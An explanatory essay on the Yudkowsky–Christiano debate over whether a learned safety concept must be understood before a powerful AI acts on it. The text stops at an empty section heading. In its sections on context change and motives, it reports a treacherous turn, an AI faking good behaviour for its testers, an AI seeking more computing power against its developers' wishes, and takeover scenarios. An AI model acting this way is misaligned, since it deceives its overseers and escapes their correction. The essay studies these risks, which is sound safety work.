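# Must programmers understand how a learned safety concept generalises before they deploy a powerful AI?

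## What is being asked, and where the question arose

A safety-relevant concept is a category that an AI system must recognise correctly to avoid doing serious harm. Examples are "harmful side effect", "deception" and "action outside its authority". Nobody has written a definition of any of these that a computer could apply, so developers teach them by example. People label thousands of cases as belonging to the category or not, and a machine-learning system finds a rule that fits the labels. The system then uses this rule, which the developers often don't know, to sort cases that nobody has labelled.

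Around 2015 and 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether programmers need to know how a learned safety concept generalises before they let a powerful AI act on it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, and Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center. They argued in the comments under an article about side effects on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

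### Learning a concept from labelled data

A classifier is a program that takes in a description of a case and returns a verdict, usually by way of a score between 0 and 1. To train one for harmful side effects, people first assemble labelled data: descriptions of cases, each with a mark, say 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The program contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and these fix the score f(x) that it gives to any description x. The parameters start out random, so the early scores are worthless. Training is a loop. The computer scores a batch of examples, measures how far the scores lie from the marks, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap, and goes on to the next batch. A common measure of the gap, for one example with mark y, is

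loss = −[y · log f(x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − f(x))].

For a harmful case (y = 1), a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the average loss. When the average loss stops falling, the developers stop training and choose a threshold score above which a case counts as harmful.

That loop moves the parameters towards agreement with the marks, and no step in it refers to harm. Many rules can agree with the same marks and differ only on cases outside the data. Generalisation is the step from the marked cases to those other cases, and the learned generalisation is the rule the trained model in fact applies to them, whatever rule its trainers had in mind.

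In *My weak claim is that the...*, a comment written during an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) gives a small example of how the concept an AI learns can differ from the one a person meant to teach. A person can see inside ten barrels, but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. The person finds this mistake absurd because red is nothing like white, but it was the sensible guess for anyone who had only the nine answers to go on.

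Developers check for bad generalisation by holding back some of the labelled data and testing the classifier on it. This works well as long as the held-back cases resemble the ones the classifier will receive in use, but often they don't. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs may be installed in a camera that runs all night. A difference between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain are called out-of-distribution, and a high test score does not guarantee that the classifier will handle them correctly.

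All this applies to a spam filter as much as to anything else. The stakes go up when an AI makes plans. A planning AI goes through many possible courses of action, predicts what each would lead to, and carries out the one that scores best. Its designers can put a learned safety concept into that score, either as a veto on any plan that the classifier marks as harmful or as a penalty, so that the AI picks the plan p with the highest value of

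benefit(p) − λ · f(p),

where f(p) is the classifier's score for harm and λ sets how much the score weighs. They have good reason to want something automatic in that place, because a fast planner may go through far more plans than people could ever read. But the search then runs over the classifier's mistakes too. If f wrongly gives a low score to one plan in ten thousand, and that plan also happens to be cheap and quick, the search will tend to land on it. This effect goes by the name of optimisation pressure: a search that picks plans because a classifier scores them well tends to find the classifier's errors.

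### Painting all the cars pink

The running example comes from Arbital's *Low impact*, a page that Yudkowsky created. Someone asks a task-based AGI to paint all cars pink. A task-based AGI is a system with roughly human breadth of ability that takes on limited jobs for a user. One effective way to paint the cars would be to release self-replicating nanomachines that coat every car and then go on replicating, with catastrophic side effects.

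Yudkowsky doubted that programmers could prevent harmful side effects by teaching the AI which parts of the world it must leave alone. Which changes are bad depends on human values in all their detail, and a list of forbidden changes fails if it leaves one out. He saw more hope in low impact, the property of doing a task with few side effects of any sort. An AI that disturbs little will disturb little of value, and "disturb little" sounds like a much simpler idea than "disturb nothing that matters". *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; finished in 2015) set out to define low impact in general terms, so that even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal would not change the world extensively.

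It turns out to be hard to write down. Suppose the AI has to minimise the number of things it affects. Every action affects everything a little (the twitch of a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that in the end tug on atoms across the galaxy), so all plans tie for the maximum and the penalty no longer influences the choice. A better attempt compares each plan with doing nothing. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, π any other policy, and o the outcome, and suppose there is some sensible measure of distance between outcomes. The penalty for π is then proportional to

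E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ],

the expected distance between the world in which the AI acts and the world in which it doesn't.

If an AI with this penalty is given the job of curing cancer, the people it saves make the world differ from the one in which it did nothing. It can therefore lower its penalty by causing enough other deaths to keep the annual number unchanged. The car painter can lower its own penalty by obscuring people's sight so that they never notice the pink. Exempting whatever follows from the finished task would also exempt the spread of the nanomachines, which follows from the paint being on the cars. People are content to see pink cars but not to be eaten by paint, and distinguishing the two effects on that basis is a value judgment, which low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers have continued to work on the problem. An episode of AXRP (2021), a podcast on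 AI safety, covers Victoria Krakovna's work on side effects, including a penalty based on how many states of the world an agent puts out of reach.

The alternative is to skip the definition and train on examples, which Yudkowsky described as possible, but "more nerve-rackingly" so. People look at the predicted consequences of various plans and label which changes are important. They would label it unimportant that ordinary pink paint alters the light coming off the cars and makes owners gasp, but important that shutting down a nuclear plant releases radioactivity. A classifier learns from these labels, and the planner consults it. Suppose every painting plan in the labelled data used brushes and spray guns. Paint that replicates is then out-of-distribution, and whether the classifier flags it depends on a rule that nobody chose. If the classifier had learned to track how much material a plan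 uses at the outset, it would pass the replicating paint.

### The exchange on Arbital

In the comments under *Low impact*, Christiano objected that nobody needs to teach the agent a list. He proposed an agent that avoids any change it predicts a person would call problematic if asked. People would only have to give the agent enough information to predict their judgments, and an agent that predicted badly would treat many changes as possibly problematic and could be cautious about them. He thought an impact measure was more likely to emerge from this learning, as one of the things a good predictor picks up, than to be designed by hand. He also asked Yudkowsky where exactly they differed, and acknowledged that they might agree about the finished agent and only emphasise different parts of how to build it.

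Yudkowsky replied that they disagreed about how much predictors could safely do automatically. He traced this to their "central disagreement-generator", the question of how much the programmers need to understand and consider explicitly. He worried that predictions of human judgment would not generalise well from the labelled cases, especially in the limited systems he expected people to build in practice. In his view, safety systems that had generalised from labelled data were "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster" if no one fully understood the generalisation and its edge cases.

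Copies of the thread omit the commenters' names and the dates, but the attribution is fairly secure. The page credits Yudkowsky as its creator, the first commenter addresses the second as the page's writer, and Yudkowsky, in a signed comment of 31 December 2015, describes the same dispute as one between "Eliezer" and "Paul". In that comment, he mostly agreed with Paul that an AI that works well with close human involvement could be turned into one that needs very little, given good enough predictions of what the people would say. But he required those predictions to be accurate in fact. A prediction that was only reasonable given the data so far, such as "red" for the tenth barrel, would not be enough.

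In another Arbital thread about the pink cars, Christiano suggested that it was an empirical question which of these problems would be hard for learning, and he wanted to find out by first setting everything up as a learning problem. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel, but he suspected that he and Christiano also disagreed about policy, specifically about how far success depends on people understanding how the system they use works.

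The word "powerful" matters to both sides. By a change of circumstances, Christiano chiefly meant the move from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which might be optimised to look low-impact. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from the same period, similarly asked that alignment methods still apply to systems much more capable than existing ones, and considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. A concept that works for today's car-painting AI may therefore also have to work for a planner whose proposals are unlike anything in the labelled data.

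### What "understand" and "must" could mean

Neither man defined "understand", and the word covers at least four different achievements. For the classifier that marks important changes, they would look like this:

1. *Having a definition of the concept.* The programmers can state what makes a side effect harmful, precisely enough that different people who apply the statement reach the same verdict. The distance from doing nothing was an attempt at this.
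2. *Knowing which features the model uses.* The programmers can say that the verdict depends on, for instance, how much material a plan moves and whether anyone gets hurt, and that the colour of the paint plays no part.
3. *Predicting its verdicts on new kinds of input.* Before anyone runs the classifier on a plan with replicating paint, the programmers can say what it will return, and on cases like that they are usually right.
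4. *Bounding its error rate.* The programmers can say that the classifier misses at most one harmful plan in a thousand, over some stated range of plans, without knowing which ones it will miss.

A team can have any of these without the others. It may have an excellent definition and a model that learned something else. It may know that the model uses the amount of material moved, but not know where the cut-off lies. It can also get an error bound by counting, without any theory of the model. If it draws 3,000 harmful plans at random from the stated range and the classifier catches every one, it can be 95 per cent confident that the classifier misses fewer than about one in a thousand. That bound holds only for plans drawn in the same way, so it does not cover a planner that searches for high-scoring plans instead of drawing them at random.

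Yudkowsky's phrase about the generalisation and its edge cases best fits understanding as the ability to predict verdicts. But he also hoped that low impact would have an understandable core, which is closer to having a definition, and his remarks about the workings of a system suggest that understanding includes knowing what goes on inside it. Christiano's proposal requires much less. If the agent predicts human judgments accurately, and acts cautiously where it can't, a credible bound on its errors would seem to be enough, and the programmers wouldn't need to understand the rest.

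"Must" is also ambiguous. It can mean that disaster is likely if programmers deploy without understanding, or that without understanding nobody is entitled to be confident, whatever the outcome. Yudkowsky asserted both in a single comment. His remark about a recipe for disaster concerns outcomes, while his remark that an explicit grasp of low impact would make the programmers less nervous concerns what they have grounds to believe. Suppose the car painter's classifier has, by luck, learned exactly the rule its trainers wanted, and deployment goes well. If the labelled plans used only brushes and spray guns, the trainers still could not have told this classifier from one that approves replicating paint, so they had no good grounds for their confidence.

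The two readings require different evidence. Showing that disaster is likely requires knowing how often learned concepts fail in deployment and how much damage those failures cause. To show that confidence is unjustified, one only has to show that the tests people ran would have given the same results if the concept had been wrong.

It is hard to deny that nobody should feel confident in a learned safety concept without some bound on its errors, and Christiano had no reason to deny it. People already rely on many classifiers for categories they could not define, so it is hard to believe that disaster is likely whenever programmers lack a definition. The serious disagreement concerns a planner more capable than any that people have tested. It is about whether anyone could trust an error bound for that planner's safety concept without being able to predict how the concept would classify new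 kinds of plan.

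## Why a concept nobody understands may fail in use

Yudkowsky's remark about recipes for disaster takes up one sentence of a comment thread. He gave most of the reasoning behind it elsewhere, chiefly in Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on AI systems that behave well while they are weak and badly once they grow stronger. Pieced together, his argument has five premises:

1. Many different rules fit the same labelled data, and training may settle on one that nobody intended.
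2. Test results support conclusions only about inputs like the ones in the test.
3. A more capable AI has options that its weaker version lacked, so the inputs change.
4. Its planner searches those options for plans that the classifier passes, and so tends to find the classifier's errors.
5. Greater general intelligence does not correct an error about where a value-laden boundary lies.

If all five premises are true, a clean record in testing gives programmers little reason to trust the concept inside a powerful AI. They need another reason, and Yudkowsky proposes understanding the rule the classifier learned. The premise about test results is close to a theorem, but the other four need more defence.

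### How many rules fit the labels

Suppose people describe each painting plan by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses solvents and whether anything in it copies itself. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions. If they label 1,000 of these, 24 remain unlabelled, and a rule can classify each of the 24 either way. So 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, agree with every label.

This doesn't show that training will pick a bad rule. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that, for many kinds of neural network, copies trained from different random starting points develop very similar boundaries between categories. Such similarity would be very unlikely if training drew its rule at random from 17 million candidates. Training evidently favours some rules strongly over others, so the number of rules that fit is a poor guide to the odds of failure.

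But training doesn't necessarily favour the rule that people meant. Ten copies of the car painter's classifier could all learn to judge a plan by how much material it uses at the outset. They would then all give the same wrong answer about replicating paint. So a weaker version of the premise still holds. The labels don't determine which rule a classifier learns, and the programmers don't know which one it learned unless somebody investigates. Experimenters can do this with data that two rules fit equally well.

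In a 2018 comment on Christiano's research, Yudkowsky described another way for a learned rule to go wrong. He expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to produce a function that only partly minimises the loss and has "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical but on which the function departs from what its trainers wanted. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He complained that Christiano often reasoned as if training for X yields X, when it yields something that mostly conforms to X. He argued that a powerful AI would run into the squiggles because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one.

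A safety classifier meant to detect harm could instead track the amount of material, or it could track something very close to harm but miss small sets of harmful cases.

### What 30,000 clean tests establish

Small holes are hard to rule out by testing. If 3,000 clean tests give a bound of about one miss in a thousand, 30,000 give about one in 10,000, again with 95 per cent confidence. (With a true miss rate of p, a clean run of 30,000 independent tests has probability (1 − p)^30,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/30,000.)

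That figure is respectable, but it too covers only plans drawn in the same way as the tests. *Context disaster* illustrates this with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about later draws from barrel A, but not about draws from barrel B.

The guarantee weakens gradually if B contains the same things as A in different proportions. Let P(x) be the frequency of a harmful plan x in testing and Q(x) its frequency in use, and let m(x) be 1 if the classifier misses x and 0 if it catches it. Let W be the largest value that Q(x)/P(x) takes for any plan. Then

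miss rate in use = Σ Q(x)·m(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)]·P(x)·m(x) ≤ W · (miss rate in testing).

If some plans are up to 1,000 times more common in use than in testing, the bound goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The miss rate could really be that high. If one in 10,000 of the harmful plans in testing were of a kind that the classifier always misses, a sample of 30,000 would contain three such plans on average, but about 5 per cent of samples would contain none, and the testers would see a perfect score. If that kind of plan then made up a tenth of the harmful plans in use, the classifier would miss a tenth of them. To get back to a bound of 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30 million tests without a miss. They would also need to know W, so they would have to know what a planner will propose before anyone has run it.

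For plans that never occur in testing, P(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound, so the classifier could miss every one of them. For example, if all the test plans used brushes and spray guns, the classifier could miss every plan that uses replicating paint.

Testing can still be useful, and Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise. Nobody can prove that electrons had the same mass before and after 1 January 2017, but everyone is right to believe it. Draws from one barrel are often good evidence about a similar barrel. Yudkowsky accepted that anyone who doubts the inference from a weak AI to a strong one needs substantive reasons to think the two cases differ, beyond general scepticism about induction.

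### More options, more problems

His main reason is that a stronger AI has more options. Arbital gives the example of an AI that its programmers train to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by being useful, which pleases everyone. As it grows more capable, it discovers tickling and then heroin, and eventually it can turn all available matter into tiny molecular smiley faces. Its goal stays the same, but the option that best satisfies it changes from harmless to catastrophic as more options become available. Arbital calls this "more options, more problems", and uses the term "context change" for any change from beneficial to detrimental operation as an AI gains capability.

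Arbital also gives the idea in symbols. Let V measure what people truly value, with zero as the value of never running the AI, and let U be the AI's own goal. At time t the AI can choose from a narrow set of policies Π₁, and at a later time u from a wider set Π₂. Write Pₜ and Pᵤ for the AI's probabilities at those times and Qₜ for the programmers' probabilities at time t. Finally, let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U by the AI's reckoning at the time, and π₂ the corresponding policy in Π₂. The problem occurs when

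E[V | π₁; Qₜ] > 0,

E[V | π₁; Pₜ] > 0,

E[V | π₂; Pᵤ] < 0,

where the last symbol in each bracket marks whose probabilities the expectation uses. In words, the programmers and the AI both expect, correctly as far as anyone knows, that the early system will do good. Later the same goal, applied to more options, selects a policy that the AI itself expects to turn out badly by human standards.

This need not involve deception. But if the second inequality is reversed, the AI already expects a bad outcome at time t while the programmers expect a good one. Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence*. The AI behaves well for now because it knows it is being watched.

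The same thing can happen to a learned safety concept inside a planner. The car painter picks the plan with the highest benefit − λ·f(p). Suppose λ is 100. Early on, the AI has two plans. Using spray guns has a benefit of 60 and a harm score of 0.02, for a total of 58. Spraying whole towns from aircraft has a benefit of 75 but a harm score of 0.90, for a total of −15. The AI chooses the spray guns, and the classifier looks excellent. Then the AI learns to design replicating paint. This plan has a benefit of 95, and the classifier gives it a harm score of only 0.05 because it uses so little material at the outset. The classifier has not changed since it passed its tests, but the new plan totals 90, so the AI chooses it.

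The philosopher John Danaher suggests that engineers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it, which he considers a forceful reply to AI catastrophe scenarios in general. This is good advice for ordinary errors, but the constraints that make the test safe also limit the AI's options, so the test leaves out those on which the classifier might fail. How serious this problem is depends on how different the new options are. A car-painting AI that gains access to a new brand of spray gun also has more options, but that is no reason to expect disaster.

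### What a planner does with a small error rate

Suppose that the testers' bound does carry over, and the classifier really does miss only one harmful plan in 10,000. Suppose also that the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans, and that the classifier misses each one independently. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

A safety check based on a learned concept might wrongly pass 1 in 10,000 harmful plans, which would be an excellent error rate for a spam filter. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan passes is about 1 per cent with 100 such plans, 63 per cent with 10,000, and nearly 100 per cent with 100,000.

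The 63 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the classifier's errors are independent. Harmful plans come in groups of similar plans, and if the 10,000 are small variations on a single plan, the classifier will probably catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. The chance that at least one gets through could then be much lower. On the other hand, a planner that uses the classifier's scores to decide where to look next will find errors faster than one that tries plans blindly. A harmful plan that passes also has to rank above the harmless ones before the AI acts on it. The figure is therefore an illustration of how search multiplies a small error rate, not a forecast.

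Arbital calls optimisation pressure on any imperfect measure of value "Goodhart's Curse", and the effect gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose all the plans are equally good, but their scores have random errors that follow a bell curve. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high with 100 plans, and about 3.9 with 10,000.

One remedy is to lower the threshold, so that the classifier flags anything faintly suspicious for people to check. In his exchange with Christiano under Arbital's article on low impact, Yudkowsky feared that a procedure strict enough to catch disasters would produce more false alarms than the checkers could handle. In his example, ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day manage 40 detailed and 400 quick checks between them. If the classifier rates the catastrophic plan as only slightly suspicious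 and ranks it 1,000th, the plan slips through whenever the AI gets permission to do anything at all. This problem depends on how well the classifier ranks plans, and with a good enough ranking 40 detailed checks a day would be plenty.

### Whether a smarter AI would notice the mistake

Yudkowsky denied that an AI clever enough to invent replicating paint would necessarily see that people don't want it. A false belief about how fast paint dries leads to failed predictions, which give the AI a reason to revise the belief, but a misplaced boundary around "important change" causes no failed predictions. The AI can foresee in perfect detail what the paint will do to a city and still classify the result as unimportant. In Arbital's terms, such questions have several reflectively stable answers, meaning that a system with any one of them could think indefinitely, get every factual question right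 and find no reason to switch.

One gap in this argument is that what people would call harmful is itself a fact about people, which a smarter AI should predict better. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that current systems first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have to grasp early what people mean by "harmlessness" and "honesty". He grants that an AI can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. But that early grasp makes it more likely that the human concepts will shape what the AI does.

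The premise is sound for a classifier that the developers trained once and then froze, because its boundary stays fixed while the surrounding AI gets smarter. The premise is much weaker if the verdict comes from the AI's best current prediction of what people would say, because the verdict then improves as the AI gets smarter. Christiano proposed this kind of predictor, and much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether that improvement can be relied on.

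### Motives that nobody can safely test

In recent years the argument has shifted from classifiers to motives, which can also contain learned concepts. An AI that refuses to deceive people, for example, has to classify its possible actions as deceptive or honest.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known recent case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On Carlsmith's reconstruction, they argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. They argue that a superintelligent AI with such drives could take over the world and pursue whatever it most wanted, with results that people would find worthless. Carlsmith also quotes their reply, from the book's online supplement, to the objection that today's systems behave strangely only in extreme cases. They reply that a superintelligent AI "would constantly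 be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because of its intelligence and its additional options. This is the same "more options" premise as in the smiley-face example.

Carlsmith doubts that the leap has to be so large. Developers might raise an AI's capability only in settings where it has no opportunity to do serious damage, then train and test it again at the new level before giving it any such opportunity. They might also keep checking a random sample of its work in use, so that the cases that matter are not out-of-distribution. More broadly, he objects that the book mostly establishes that generalisation will be imperfect. An argument for catastrophe must also show that the imperfections occur in situations an AI will really meet, and that they lead it to seize power rather than, say, behave oddly. This objection seems right, and it is also a fair criticism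 of the phrase "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster".

Yet Carlsmith has what may be the most persuasive version of the worry. In another essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he divides inputs into safe ones, where an AI has no real chance of successfully going rogue, and dangerous ones, where it does. People who rely on the AI's motives to keep it from going rogue are relying on them for the dangerous inputs. But testing the motives directly on those inputs runs the same risk the test was meant to rule out, and nobody gets to try again after a full loss of control. So all the evidence has to come from safe inputs. Carlsmith calls this the problem of generalisation without room for mistakes.

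He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself. A person can be quite sure that his best friend wouldn't murder him, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity. Engineers got astronauts onto the Moon without a string of failed landings first. And the AI doesn't have to behave well on every conceivable dangerous input, only on the ones it will meet. Five further difficulties make the AI case worse, in his view:

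- people may be unable to tell whether the AI's behaviour was good, even on safe inputs;
- they may be able to tell and still fail to train the behaviour they want;
- some safe inputs are unavailable, such as those from a world where somebody has already cured cancer;
- the AI may be trying to mislead its testers;
- nobody understands very well how it works inside.

Carlsmith illustrates what success could look like with an imagined AI that has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The AI can always press a button to get more computing power, but its developers don't want it to. They can train it on other people, hold back fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and check that it leaves the button alone the first time it meets each group. If it does, there is no special reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans. But the step from safe to dangerous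 inputs may not resemble any step that people can test beforehand, particularly if the AI has become more capable at the same time.

Carlsmith ultimately wants a mature science of how AIs generalise, good enough to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody can try. This would be understanding in the sense of being able to predict verdicts on new kinds of input. He leaves open how much of it would come from looking inside the model and how much from large numbers of behavioural experiments.

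The experiments are informative only if the AI isn't faking its behaviour. Danaher worried that this kind of suspicion would make every piece of evidence worthless. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a man who is about to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a crook steal ten billion. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show whether he is honest, because a crook would hand them over too. Yudkowsky concluded that the evidence would have to come from something other than short-term outward behaviour, such as a record of the AI's thoughts that begins before it could have learned to hide them.

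### Whether adversarial examples are mistakes

For a long time the best evidence for squiggles was the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered too slightly for most people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Yudkowsky had such examples in mind when he worried that a classifier for low impact would fail in some odd case, as image networks do when given the right pattern of static. The natural interpretation is that such a network has a defect, a spot where its rule fails for no reason.

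Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for a different interpretation. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if it still correlates after the worst alteration δ from some permitted set Δ(x):

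E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Some features are useful but not robust, meaning that they predict the label well in ordinary data but a tiny change to the input can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears and tail over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

To test this, they altered images imperceptibly so that a standard classifier would put them in the wrong category, then labelled each image with that category. A picture that any person would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images, and it did well on unaltered images with correct labels. The new network had little else to learn about cats from, so the faint patterns that had fooled the old classifier must be real signs of a cat in real photographs.

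The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues counts against the idea that learned functions contain random junk, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to deploy a safety concept. The labels were right and the network found something that does predict them, but it was still not what people meant. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this. If anything, the experiment is an example of many rules fitting the same labels. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that methods that push a network's explanations towards what people find meaningful will hide features the network really uses.

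The later paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are artefacts of a dataset from those entangled with patterns people would recognise, which suggests that some of the strangeness is only apparent. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues set out to separate the kinds. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an image that the original misclassified also shifted the copies' outputs. If it did, it was exploiting features of the data that all the networks had learned. If it didn't, the fault lay in the original network, and they called this an adversarial bug. When they cropped, flipped or slightly rotated images of this second kind, the network returned to the right answer about 86 per cent of the time,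 whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

So squiggles in Yudkowsky's sense exist, as do features that are predictive but alien, and the two need different remedies. If several safety classifiers were trained separately on the same labels, a majority vote could correct errors from a bug that affects only one of them, but not errors from an alien feature, because all of them would have learned it.

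The main remedy researchers have tried for both is adversarial training, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on this worry, presents as a further use of the optimisation that caused the problem. Instead of minimising the loss on each training example, developers minimise the worst loss that any small alteration of the example can produce. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained this way resist bugs strikingly well and that it takes larger alterations to fool them. But the protection breaks down once the alterations are large enough to shift the predictive features themselves. Researchers also hoped to clean the fragile features out of the data and then train normally. At one strength of alteration, adversarial training gave 61.6 per cent accuracy and training on cleaned data gave 2.0 per cent, apparently because the cleaned data still contained fragile features. As of 2026,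 robustness to small changes in small images is better than it was when Yudkowsky wrote, but far from complete, and the difference between paint that replicates and paint that doesn't is not a small change.

### Whether anyone searches for the worst case

Someone could accept all of this and still not be alarmed. Adversarial examples come from a deliberate search for failure, and that isn't how people use classifiers. A network that somebody can trick into calling a cat a toaster may still recognise practically every cat that walks past the camera. Carlsmith makes much of this point. He thinks image classifiers are often reliable enough on unfamiliar photographs in spite of their non-human way of sorting them, and he suspects that an AI's sense of which actions its instructions rule out could be reliable in the same way. (He adds that standards should be radically higher for an AI that might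 destroy the world.)

He also notes that recognising an unfamiliar cat requires a concept that roughly matches the human one, while producing the most cat-like image possible requires a much closer match, because the search for the maximum will exploit every difference. An honest person, he observes, rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. If safety concepts work as filters in this way, they may be under far less optimisation pressure than an AI's ultimate goals would be.

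Yudkowsky's side replies that a planner searches for the worst case even if nobody wants it to. In his original comment about static, Yudkowsky specified that the pressure would come from a planning module trying to avoid dangerous impacts.

Carlsmith's filter only partly escapes this problem, as the car painter example shows. Under the penalty, every reduction in f(p) raises a plan's total, so the planner is directly rewarded for making plans look harmless. If the penalty is replaced with a veto on any plan that scores above 0.5, a plan gains nothing by scoring 0.01 instead of 0.2, which removes part of the pressure. But replicating paint, with its harm score of 0.05, also passes the veto, and its benefit of 95 still beats the spray guns' 60. The planner chooses the most effective plan that passes, without trying to fool the filter, so if dangerous shortcuts tend to be effective, the filter's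 errors will be over-represented among the chosen plans. Carlsmith lists this problem, which he calls "nearest unblocked neighbor", among the biggest obstacles to keeping a goal-directed AI within limits. His optimism is mostly about systems of intermediate ability whose dangerous options people can still restrict.

The comparison with everyday image classifiers is fair, then, for a planner with few harmful options, and a tested error rate may be good enough. The comparison isn't fair for a very capable planner, and in that case understanding the learned rule would help in a way that more tests of the old kind could not. Programmers who knew that their classifier tracked the amount of starting material could predict, before any planner searched for a loophole, that it would pass replicating paint. They could then label some examples and retrain it. Understanding may be less useful against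 squiggles, because a scatter of small holes might lack the short description that a wrong rule can have. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that some of what these networks compute can't be compressed into an explanation.

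## Why a learned predictor might be trusted

Christiano thinks a good learner of safety concepts will do better than a rule that programmers write by hand, and that people can arrange its training so that they survive its remaining mistakes. He has never argued that powerful AI is safe. On AXRP in December 2021, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation, and that the loss would be close to total if people got alignment as wrong as possible.

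### From "big change" to "important change"

Christiano's argument in the Arbital thread starts with a learner that can't learn the concept it needs. Suppose the car painter's AI can't learn which changes are important, because that depends on too much of what people value, but it can learn which changes are big. It can still use size as evidence of importance. If 1 per cent of big changes turn out to be important, the AI can give every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. A learner that can represent "big change" should therefore predict importance at least as well as this crude rule, because it could use the rule itself. Christiano concluded that people could get at least as much safety from such a predictor, properly used, as from first teaching the AI a measure of impact and then flagging whatever scores high.

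Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 changes. Of these, 200 are big, 2 of the big ones are important, and none of the small ones are. If people review every change with a predicted chance of being important of 1 per cent or more, they review the 200 big changes and catch both important ones. Reviewing the other 198 is a nuisance, but nobody has to define importance.

Training also pushes the learner to take the size of a change into account. Under the loss formula for classifiers, a predictor that ignores size and gives every change a 0.2 per cent chance has an average loss of about 0.0144, compared with about 0.0112 for the rule that gives big changes a 1 per cent chance and small changes zero.

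However, a predictor can beat the size rule on average loss and still be more dangerous. For example, one might score the first important change at 0.9 and everything else, including the second important change, at 0.0001. Its average loss is about 0.0094, the lowest of the three, but it catches only one of the two important changes. Developers can penalise misses more heavily in training, which helps, but they still get a result about an average.

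Christiano himself considered a similar worry. He asked whether Yudkowsky was concerned that a predictor of objectionable changes might learn a strategy that performs better in simple environments but generalises worse than the cautious size-based one. He also asked whether Yudkowsky thought programmers could directly specify a measure of impact that would still work in radically different contexts, where a learned measure would not.

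The example fails more badly under the change Christiano mainly had in mind, a cleverer planner whose plans may be optimised to look low-impact. Suppose such a planner proposes 1,000 changes, and again 200 look big. This time 10 are important, but 9 of them look small because, like replicating paint, they start with very little material. Reviewing the 200 now catches only 1 of the 10. The predictor may still do as well as the size rule, as Christiano argued, but the size rule no longer works.

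It would help if the AI judged size by a plan's eventual effects, since paint that covers a continent is a big change by any standard. But if starting size and eventual size always go together in the labelled plans, the labels don't determine which one the AI learns.

### Caution, and the people who do the checking

Christiano expected a poor predictor to be unsure about many changes and therefore cautious. This works if the predictor is unsure where it is wrong. The size rule doesn't meet that condition, because it gives small changes no chance of being important, even when they are. Caution also makes work, because somebody has to review whatever the AI is unsure about.

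Yudkowsky's reply concerned the amount of checking required. His ten checkers, who can make 440 checks a day between them, would not reach a catastrophic act that the AI ranked 1,000th on its list that day. They would reach it on the third day if the list stayed the same and the AI waited, but a busy planner keeps adding to the list. At 10,000 changes a day, in the proportions of the first example, 2,000 are big and 20 of those are important. A predictor that gives every big change the same 1 per cent chance of being important can't help the team choose among them, so even if a quick check is always enough, the team will miss about 16 of the 20 on an average day.

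Yudkowsky expected this sort of flood because he thought the AI would lack the information and the cognitive capacity to tell disasters from false alarms. He thought Christiano's intuition was that there would be only a few obvious things to check. Neither had data on how well a predictor would rank a real planner's proposals.

Yudkowsky suggests something similar as a fallback in his Arbital page on low impact. He describes a reliable impact measure that would sort a plan's effects by size, so that no large effect escaped the operators' notice. Both men were therefore willing to use the size of effects to direct people's attention, but they disagreed about whether the programmers need to know what the AI counts as a large effect.

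### The trouble with writing the rule by hand

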